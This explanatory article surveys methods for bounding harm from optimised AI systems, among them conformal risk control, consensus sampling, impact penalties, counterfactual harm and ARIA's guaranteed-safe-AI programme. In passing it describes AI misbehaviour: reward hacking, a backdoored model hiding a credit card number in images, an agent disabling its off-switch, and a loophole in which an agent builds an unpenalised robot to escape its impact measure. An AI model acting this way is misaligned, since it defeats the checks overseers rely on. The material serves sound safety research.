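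(number of harmful answers that pass + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

In the 10,000-answer example, 20 harmful answers pass, so the left-hand side is 21/10,001, or 0.21 per cent. The threshold is acceptable if α is 0.21 per cent and too loose if α is 0.1 per cent.

The proof adds the next, unlabelled answer to the other n. Someone who knew all n + 1 labels could set a threshold that let through at most a share α of the answers as harmful passes. If the answers are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new answer is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its probability of being a harmful pass is at most α. The developer doesn't know the new label, so the formula adds 1 to the count to cover the worst case, in which the new answer is a harmful pass. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never lets more harm through.

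The added 1 also sets a minimum number of labels. Even if no harmful answer passes, the developer needs at least 999 labels for a limit of 1 in 1,000 and at least 999,999 for a limit of 1 in a million.

Conformal risk control bounds harm as labelled by people, whereas InferenceGuard's theorem bounds a score. Conformal risk control's bound holds even if the score it uses is inaccurate, but an inaccurate score makes the system less useful. If 5 per cent of answers are harmful and the score is unrelated to harm, ensuring that no more than 0.2 per cent of all answers are both harmful and accepted means rejecting about 96 per cent of all answers. The labels may also differ from true harm. If annotators approve the answer about paracetamol, the calculation counts it as harmless.

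The labels can describe consequences as well as text. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) apply the method to AI agents that operate mobile phones. Their labels record whether an action would lead to an unsafe outcome, such as an unintended payment. A network called the Guardian gives each proposed tap, swipe or typed entry a risk score, and the agent carries out the action if the score is below the calibrated threshold. Otherwise, a second model recommends asking the user to confirm, reconsidering the action, or abandoning it. Feng and colleagues report that the system met its risk target on several benchmarks, including one they built from 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks.

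They overstate the guarantee, however, when they write that with α = 0.01, no more than 1 per cent of autonomous actions are harmful on average. Their formula counts harmful executed actions as a share of all *proposed* actions. If the agent carries out only a tenth of its proposals, up to 10 per cent of the actions it carries out could be harmful without breaking the limit. A developer who cares about that share has to measure it separately.

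Exchangeability can also fail in use, because consecutive actions in one task depend on each other and people install new apps. Feng and colleagues divide the calibration data into blocks to reduce the first problem and reweight it to reduce the second. If an app accounts for 10 per cent of the calibration data and 30 per cent of real use, its examples count three times as much. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) develops a version of the standard method that does not require exchangeability. Reweighting by app works because the developer can count apps, but nobody has a comparable count of the prompts an attacker will invent.

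Some experiments replace the human labels with another model's scores. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) controls toxicity in the worst part of the distribution instead of the average. In its test, LLaMA 2 7B wrote 40 answers to each prompt, and Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, stood in for the human annotator. The filter used a version of Detoxify that the researchers had retrained on biased data. This is a sensible way to study how disagreement between scorers affects the method, but it cannot measure toxicity that Detoxify misses.

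### Selecting after calibration

Selection breaks exchangeability even if the prompts stay the same. Suppose the developer calibrates the filter on ordinary answers, with a limit of 0.21 per cent, and then has the system draw 100 passing answers and return the most helpful. The returned answer is no longer like a random calibration answer, and in the worst case it is harmful 19 per cent of the time. The calibration was correct for the system before the developer added the ranking.

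The obvious solution is to label the whole system's outputs, which is a straightforward audit if the developer has already finalised the filter, the ranking and n.

Using those labels to choose the threshold is harder, because a stricter filter no longer guarantees less harm. At a strict setting, the only answer to pass might be a harmful one that the filter misclassifies. A looser setting might admit a harmless and more helpful answer, which the system would return instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when harm can rise as the filter gets stricter, their ordinary procedure can fail almost completely. They restore the guarantee by treating a threshold as harmful on a given prompt if it, or any stricter one, leads to harm, but this can make the filter much stricter than it needs to be.

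Choosing between whole systems creates another bias. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate models, each of which gives harmful answers 2 per cent of the time, and wants one that does so at most 1 per cent of the time. If the developer tests each model on 200 separate answers, each has about a 24 per cent chance of appearing to meet the limit. The chance that at least one appears to meet it is over 99 per cent, even though none does.

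*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of policy in the calibration. It starts with a policy known to be safe enough, π₀, and a more heavily optimised policy, π. For a cap β, it defines a compromise policy that gives each answer y the smaller of π(y) and β · π₀(y), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A small enough β gives the safe policy, and a large enough β gives the optimised one.

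The method estimates each compromise's harm from labelled outputs of earlier policies, initially just the safe one. If a compromise makes an answer three times as likely, that answer counts three times as much. The search starts with the smallest cap and works upwards, stopping before the estimate, plus an allowance for the unseen next answer, exceeds α. The resulting guarantee is

average harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · δ,

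where B is the greatest possible harm and δ measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one calibration example changed. With α = 0.01, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 2 per cent.

Rescaling after the cap is applied raises every probability again, so an answer can still become more common by a factor larger than the cap. In the 10,000-answer example, if the optimised policy is best-of-100 and the missed answers score highest, a cap of 5 reduces the chance of harm from 19 per cent to 5.3 per cent, which is still 25 times the base rate. The protection comes from checking the labelled data at each cap.

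In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem resembling protein design. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals soon broke the problem's constraints. Prinster and colleagues' method kept the violation rate near the chosen limit. Fairly loose limits, above 60 per cent, even led to slightly better sequences because the system wasted fewer attempts. A violation here is only a useless sequence, so the result does not show that such loose limits would be acceptable for dangerous answers.

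The theorem assumes exact weights, but these take too much computation, so the software approximates them. The guarantee is also an average over prompts. Prinster and colleagues point out that this makes it more useful for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population than for judging whether a particular answer is safe.

Editing an answer after filtering can also undo a guarantee. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes methods that remove doubtful claims from a model's answer until a calibrated limit holds. The remaining text is often incomplete or unhelpful, so some systems have a language model repair it, which can introduce new false claims. The paper instead seeks to steer the model towards useful answers that already lie within the high-confidence region.

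### Comparing several models

In a reward-model ensemble, the developer trains several reward models and ranks answers by the average or lowest score they receive. This can help when one model overrates an answer and others don't. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, both in reinforcement learning and when reranking finished answers. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from general text, than when they differed only in later fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate hacking, because in some cases all members made similar errors.

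Shared errors matter more than the number of members. The filter in the 10,000-answer example misses 20 of the 500 harmful answers, or 4 per cent. If three such filters made independent mistakes, and the system rejected anything that any of them flagged, they would together miss about 0.03 harmful answers on average. If half of each filter's misses came from a blind spot common to all three, they would together miss about ten, and adding a hundred more filters with the same blind spot would not catch those ten. Each added filter would also reject some harmless answers.

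Later ensembles need less compute and are more varied, but they still have this dependence. According to the survey in *UMM-RM* (2025), the members of some ensembles share one large network and differ only in a small output layer. Another design gives each member a small set of extra trainable weights, and it was more effective against reward hacking in one comparison. Other researchers average the weights of models trained under different conditions or stress the need for diverse reward signals. None of these methods helps when the labels omit a danger. If the reward models all learned from annotators who approved the paracetamol answer, they will probably approve it too.

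Consensus sampling compares the models that write the answers and uses no safety metric at all. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed it for harms that inspection cannot detect, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. Suppose the developer has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm runs for up to R rounds:

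1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k models would give that exact answer.
3. Return the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. If no round returns an answer, abstain.

If s = 2 and three models give an answer probabilities of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, its acceptance rate is 0.07/0.08, or 87.5 per cent. If one model gives an answer a probability of 0.3 and the other two give it one in a million, the acceptance rate is about 1 in 100,000.

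The chance that a round produces a given answer is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance rate gives the average of the s smallest probabilities, which cannot exceed the average over the s safest models. Summed over all harmful answers and R rounds, the chance of harm is therefore at most R times the average for those models. If they do harm 0.21 per cent of the time and R is 4, the chance of harm is at most 0.84 per cent, however malicious the other models are. The proof holds for any definition of harm that sorts individual answers into safe and unsafe, even if nobody has written that definition down.

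The algorithm abstains when the models rarely give the same answers. Kalai and colleagues measure overlap by taking the smallest probability that any safe model gives each answer and adding these up. If two of three models are safe and overlap by at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 66 per cent at R = 4 and 4 per cent at R = 30. Raising R makes the system answer more often but weakens the limit on harm. For long texts, overlap may be tiny even between harmless models, because the same thing can be written in many ways. The method suits yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and other narrow outputs much better than essays.

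Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, using two ordinary sources and one that hid a fictitious credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts at R = 1, 23 per cent at R = 2, 10 per cent at R = 3 and none at R = 4. This was an easy test, as they acknowledge, because the malicious source gave its own image a probability of 1. The two ordinary sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12 per cent.

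The method does not protect against a mistake that the models share. If all three produce the answer that the two remedies are fine together, their agreement makes the algorithm more likely to return it. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than k − s models, while a jailbreak often works on many models at once. They also note that the guarantee applies to one response at a time, so risk can accumulate over repeated use.

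*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm to abstain less often. The modified version stores the candidates that fail the acceptance test, and if every round fails, it tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return a stored candidate. This halves abstentions for the same R. But these stored candidates failed the test that Kalai and colleagues' bound depends on, so the bound does not cover them.

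### The methods compared

| Method | What is bounded | What must be true | What is lost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Average harm, at 1/q times the reference model's | The reference model rarely does harm on the prompts in question | The very highest-scoring answers, and tasks the reference model seldom solves |
| Inference-time pessimism | Shortfall in average true reward | The reward model is accurate on ordinary answers, the reference model often gives good ones, and β suits both | Some of the gain from a good reward model |
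| HedgeTune | Nothing for certain; it estimates the best stopping point | The true scores are right, and the average true reward has a single peak | Further gains on prompts where the proxy remains reliable |
| Reward-model ensemble | Nothing for certain | The members make different errors | Harmless answers that one member wrongly marks down |
| Conformal risk control | Labelled harm, as a share of all drafts or proposed actions | The labels are right, new cases resemble the calibration cases, and nothing selects among the results afterwards | Answers and actions that the filter blocks |
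| Conformal policy control | Average labelled harm of the chosen policy, at slightly more than α | The starting policy is safe enough, prompts stay similar, and the weights are accurate | Improvements that require moving far from the starting policy |
| Consensus sampling | Chance of harm, at R times the average of the s safest models | At least s models are safe, and they often give the same answers | Questions on which it abstains, and good answers that only one model would give |

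## The search for definitions that withstand optimisation

All of these methods start with an imperfect metric and limit the damage that selecting on it can do. A more ambitious idea is to define safety so accurately that developers could optimise for the definition as hard as they liked. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on unhackability allows for this, since a metric that ranks every policy exactly as true harm does would be unhackable, but the theorem doesn't show how to find such a metric.

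### True Names

The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the term True Name for a mathematical formulation robust enough to keep working as intended under heavy optimisation. In his main example, from computer security, a device that handles secret signals leaks faint radio waves. Its designers ensure that the radio waves have zero correlation with the secrets, but an adversary still recovers some of the secrets using more elaborate statistics.

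For example, suppose the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio signal Y is X². Their correlation is exactly zero, because correlation only measures straight-line relationships and this one is a curve. But when Y is 0, the adversary knows that X is 0, and when Y is 1, the adversary knows that X is either −1 or 1. The adversary can therefore guess the secret correctly two times in three, compared with one in three without the radio.

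The designers should have used mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. In this case it is 0.64 nats, out of the 1.10 nats needed to identify the secret completely. If it were zero, P(x, y) would equal P(x) · P(y) for every pair, so observing the radio signal would leave the odds on every secret unchanged. However clever the adversary, a third of the guesses would be right. Wentworth concludes that Goodhart's law is avoidable, at least sometimes.

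Wentworth would like something similar for human values or, failing that, a "pointer" to them. A pointer is a process that reliably produces the right target without anyone writing it down. In a well-known story, Soviet planners rewarded a nail factory for the number of nails and got tiny, useless ones, then rewarded weight and got lumps of steel. Competitive markets and sellers' reputations solved the problem without a formula for a good nail. Formalising even "Alice wants the apple" requires definitions of goals and of Alice's model of the world, so people who share Wentworth's view tend to work on these basic concepts before values.

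Critics of the security example point out that confirming that mutual information is exactly zero would take infinitely many measurements. Wentworth replies that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. If a metric is always within ε of the true value, the option that maximises it is at most 2ε worse than the best one. With ε = 0.1 on a ten-point scale, the loss is at most 0.2. This is correct, but developers of reward models usually measure average error, and the failures in earlier sections came from a few answers on which the metric was badly wrong.

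The designers might also overlook a signal. Suppose the secret is a single bit, the radio emits a random bit, and the device's electricity use is high exactly when the two bits differ. Neither the radio nor the electricity use alone has any mutual information with the secret, yet someone who observes both can always work out the secret. Mutual information is still the right definition, but the designers have to apply it to everything the adversary can observe, taken together, and the definition doesn't specify what that includes.

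Some concepts may have no True Name. It is hard to imagine one for "crab" or "ghost", and harm could be similar. People's preferences come from a lifetime of particular experiences, contradict each other, and sometimes concern things that don't exist. People also disagree about what counts as harm, so a definition would have to take sides. Defenders of the search for True Names answer that heat and motion looked just as messy until somebody found the right definition. That is a reasonable reading of history, but their position would be hard to refute because they can blame any failure on too short a search.

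A clean definition can also miss what people care about. Researchers have a formal account of agents that build successors and prove properties of them, but the practical worry is how the successors behave. Even a correct theory may leave most of the work undone. The Standard Model of physics covers the forces that fold a protein, but predicting the folded shape still required AlphaFold, a neural network trained on known structures.

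Finally, developers may not need a True Name if they optimise only moderately. Best-of-4 sampling can make missed harm at most four times as common, so a decent classifier may be good enough. Stronger optimisers increase the need for a True Name, so Wentworth's case is strongest for systems that search far more thoroughly than people can check. Nobody knows how much optimisation ordinary methods can withstand, which explains much of the disagreement.

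### Penalising impact

Impact measures are one way around the difficulty of defining harm. They penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires, whether the change is good or bad.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. It compares the current state s with a baseline state b, which is how things would have been if the agent had done nothing:

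d(s, b) = (1/N) · Σ max( R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0 ).

The sum runs over all N possible states x, and R(s, x) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from s to x. The agent maximises its task reward minus a multiple of d. Suppose a room has 100 possible states, half of them with a vase intact, and let R be 1 if a state is reachable and 0 if it isn't. Breaking the vase puts 50 states out of reach, so d is 0.5. Moving the vase to another shelf leaves d at 0, because the agent can move it back.

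Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2019, looks instead at what the agent could still achieve. It uses a set of auxiliary goals and computes

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on goal i after taking action a in state s. If three goals would be worth 10 each after doing nothing, and 10, 4 and 11 after some action, the penalty is 0 + 6 + 1 = 7. The agent subtracts a scaled version of this from its reward. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off-switch, for example, increases what it can achieve.

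Turner and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes. In one of them, a crate stands between the agent and its goal, and the quickest route pushes the crate into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. An agent with only the task reward took that route. The penalised agent took a longer one that left the crate movable, even though its auxiliary goals were randomly generated rather than designed to protect the crate.

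Both measures need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can create perverse incentives. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the vase would have smashed, so the agent can remove its penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, as Turner and colleagues do, removes this incentive but also removes some good ones. For example, an agent that has left a door open on a windy day gains nothing by closing it, even if the wind is about to blow a vase over.

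Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, pointed out a loophole that is harder to close. Attainable utility preservation measures only the agent's own abilities. The agent could build a second robot with no impact penalty and have it hold the agent back just enough to keep every Qᵢ where it would have been anyway. The agent might incur a brief penalty during construction, but after that its measured impact is zero while the second robot carries out the task by any means available.

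Because the measures leave out values, they also can't distinguish harm from other changes. Cracking an egg for breakfast is as irreversible as breaking a vase, and curing a disease has an enormous impact. In the paracetamol example, the assistant's "yes" hardly affects what the assistant could achieve later, so attainable utility preservation would barely penalise it unless one of the auxiliary goals depended on the user's liver.

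### Harm compared with what would have happened

Richens and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022). On their definition, an action harms someone to the extent that the person would have been better off under a default action. If action a led to outcome y, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max( U(y*) − U(y), 0 ),

where y* is an outcome that might have followed the default action, P(y* | a, y) is its probability given what actually happened, and U is the value of an outcome to the person. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, a patient who dies after a treatment but would have lived without it has suffered a harm of 1. A patient who would have died anyway has suffered none.

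Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that half of patients survive untreated. Treatment A cures 60 per cent of those who would have died and does nothing to the others. Treatment B cures the disease in 80 per cent of all patients but causes a fatal allergic reaction in the remaining 20 per cent. For every 100 patients:

| | No treatment | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
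| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Survive because of the treatment | – | 30 | 40 |
| Die because of the treatment | – | 0 | 10 |

A system that maximises survival would rank the two treatments equally. Most doctors would choose A, and so would a system that subtracts some multiple of expected harm from survival. Richens and colleagues prove that algorithms that cannot reason counterfactually will choose needlessly harmful policies after some changes in their environment. They also apply the definition to a model of drug doses learned from clinical trials and find doses that do significantly less harm without being less effective.

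A randomised trial would show that 50 per cent of patients survive without treatment and 80 per cent survive with B. It can't show how many patients B killed, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without treatment. B killed none of the 20 patients with the allergy if they would all have died of the disease anyway, and all 20 if they would all have survived it. The figure of 10 comes from the causal model, which assumes that the allergy is unrelated to who would have survived. The trial results for A and B are identical, so the entire difference in harm comes from the causal model. For this reason, some statisticians object to basing any decisions on such quantities.

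**The default action.** Suppose that of every 100 users who ask about the two remedies, 70 would take both if the assistant said nothing, 5 would after a warning, and all 100 would after a "yes". The "yes" then causes 30 double doses compared with silence, and 95 compared with a warning. A developer who makes silence the default therefore gets a harm figure less than a third as large as with a warning as the default. Silence can then never count as harmful, even if a user is describing the symptoms of a heart attack.

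A similar problem arises when something else would have caused the same damage. If a search engine would have given the user the same bad advice, the assistant did no counterfactual harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) avoid this by asking whether the action actually caused an outcome worse than some default level of well-being. This fits ordinary judgements about blame better, but somebody has to set the default. Richens and colleagues let it vary with context, which seems sensible. In medicine, an established standard of care could supply it, but no such standard exists for most of what people ask a chatbot.

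### Proofs about outcomes

InferenceGuard's almost-sure theorem concerns the text that a model writes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs about what happens as a result. Their position paper has 17 authors, including Halpern, and describes a family of approaches with three components:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
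- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

For the question about the cold remedy, the specification might be that the user never exceeds the safe daily dose of paracetamol. The world model would have to include the ingredients of both products and how the user is likely to act on each possible answer. With that specification and a complete world model, no verifier could certify a plain "yes". But if the model's entry for the cold remedy omits its paracetamol, the verifier will certify "yes" and she will still take a double dose. It will also certify "yes" if the entry is complete but the remedy contains something that reacts badly with her blood-pressure tablets, because the specification mentions only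 paracetamol. Both proofs are logically valid, and the verifier cannot detect either mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. They recommend checking the model's predictions while the system runs and switching to a trusted backup when the predictions fail. This works best when mistakes show up quickly, whereas liver damage from a week of double doses would appear too late for the switch to prevent it.

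People are particularly hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting one, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This is safer than trusting a single prediction, but the range must not be too wide. If it includes a user who doubles every dose she reads about, the verifier will reject every answer that mentions a dose.

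Some critics object that the world is too complex to model. Proponents of world models reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can examine them. For example, a regulator can read a specification and dispute it, which is much harder to do with the weights of a cost model.

The specification is the bigger problem for general-purpose systems. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications from level 0, which has no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. Level 1 relies on human judges' intuitions, and level 3 uses hand-written rules for limited properties. They acknowledge that a proxy for harm can fail once a system optimises for it, so a specification may have to be highly accurate.

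They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, which reduces the pressure to keep optimising. This is an advantage over a reward with no upper limit, but the system will still optimise for something else, such as helpfulness, among the options the specification allows. This alone can make missed harm much more common, as in the 10,000-answer example.

Critics doubt that an adequate specification for a general-purpose system is any easier to write than a full account of human values. Such a specification would have to let an assistant change someone's mind with a good argument but not by manipulation, and nobody knows how to state that difference formally. A very cautious specification might permit nothing useful. Some supporters largely accept this criticism and think highly capable general-purpose chatbots can't be made safe until researchers work out how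 to specify human values.

### Uncertainty about the theory

A world model can be wrong, so a bound on the probability of harm is more useful if it allows for several competing theories. Bengio and colleagues derived such bounds in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The system assigns a prior probability to each theory of how the world works and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Before each action, a guardrail calculates the probability that the action would violate the safety specification under each theory that remains plausible, and uses the highest.

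The main difficulty is deciding how unlikely a theory must become before the guardrail can ignore it. In simplified form, one of the arguments runs as follows. Misleading data can lower the probability of the true theory, but they rarely lower it by much. By Ville's inequality, the result about fair games that Einbinder and colleagues also use, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

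true chance of a violation ≤ the highest chance given by any theory whose current probability is at least δ × (prior of the true theory).

Suppose the developer is confident that the true theory had a prior of at least 1 per cent, and sets δ at 5 per cent. The guardrail must then consider every theory with a current probability of at least 0.05 per cent. Three theories remain for some proposed action:

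| Theory | Current probability | Chance of a violation if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 0.1% |
| B | 2.9% | 2% |
| C | 0.1% | 60% |

The average chance of a violation is about 0.2 per cent, but the bound is 60 per cent, so the guardrail would block the action. This prevents a probable disaster if C is true, but if C is false, it blocks a useful action until further data bring C's probability below the threshold. The bound also fails if the true theory isn't on the list. Calculating exact probabilities for a realistic set of theories is far beyond current computers.

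The theories in this argument make different predictions but share one definition of a violation. If a violation means that the cost model's total exceeds 10, every theory can correctly predict that the answer about paracetamol will not be one. A developer could add competing definitions of harm to the list, but ordinary observations would not help to choose between them. Data can show that double doses damage livers, but they can show whether causing someone distress counts as harm only if people label the examples, and the bound then depends on those people's judgement.

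### Where a specification may be good enough

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that much valuable work needs no general definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a computer that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Other supporters suggest robots that install solar panels without injuring animals or damaging buildings, and that speak to people only from a fixed script. The specifications for such systems can be short enough for experts to read in full.

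Encryption software is a good example because its designers know quite precisely what it should do. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced formal proofs about the Signal messaging app's encryption protocol, which WhatsApp also uses. According to a Punjabi report by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), researchers worked with AI models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote the proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks each step. The work took four weeks. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure.

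Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million show that the compiled program, the version a processor runs, meets its specification. The agents flagged 1 per cent of the code for people to check. No human team could read all 6.5 million lines closely, but none needs to if the checking software is sound and the specifications are right.

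The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that the proofs cover only parts of the protocol, and quotes the DeepMind researcher Swarat Chaudhuri as saying there is "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software. Proofs about the encryption also can't keep a conversation private if someone invites the wrong person. In March 2025, American officials accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group in which they were discussing air strikes on Yemen.

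The largest public programme in this area has also moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI with £59 million and Dalrymple as director. The programme originally planned to show that advanced AI could run physical systems under mathematical guarantees. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes an early project to write safety specifications for AI agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Grid operators had been unwilling to adopt the technique without safety guarantees.

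In November 2025, ARIA stopped an £18 million plan to develop its own machine-learning capabilities. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected ordinary commercial progress to supply many of those capabilities soon. He also argues that a proof checker is much harder to reward-hack than a set of tests, because the AI must prove its code correct in all cases, not just those tested.

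A gap in a formal specification can be exploited even when a program is proved to meet the specification. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will correctly accept a proof that it does.

Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the programme's current plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. ARIA has put the £18 million into tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs and help people check them. The original plan also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", which would allow an action only if it came with a proof of safety. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely and concentrates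 on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

That choice has a good precedent. In an earlier American military programme, software with formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including attacks on a helicopter designed to carry a crew. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as power grids, but the existing projects will run to their scheduled end.

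Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine with particular care. Her example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, so the dispute over defaults applies to it too. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, also funds research on how the people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks.
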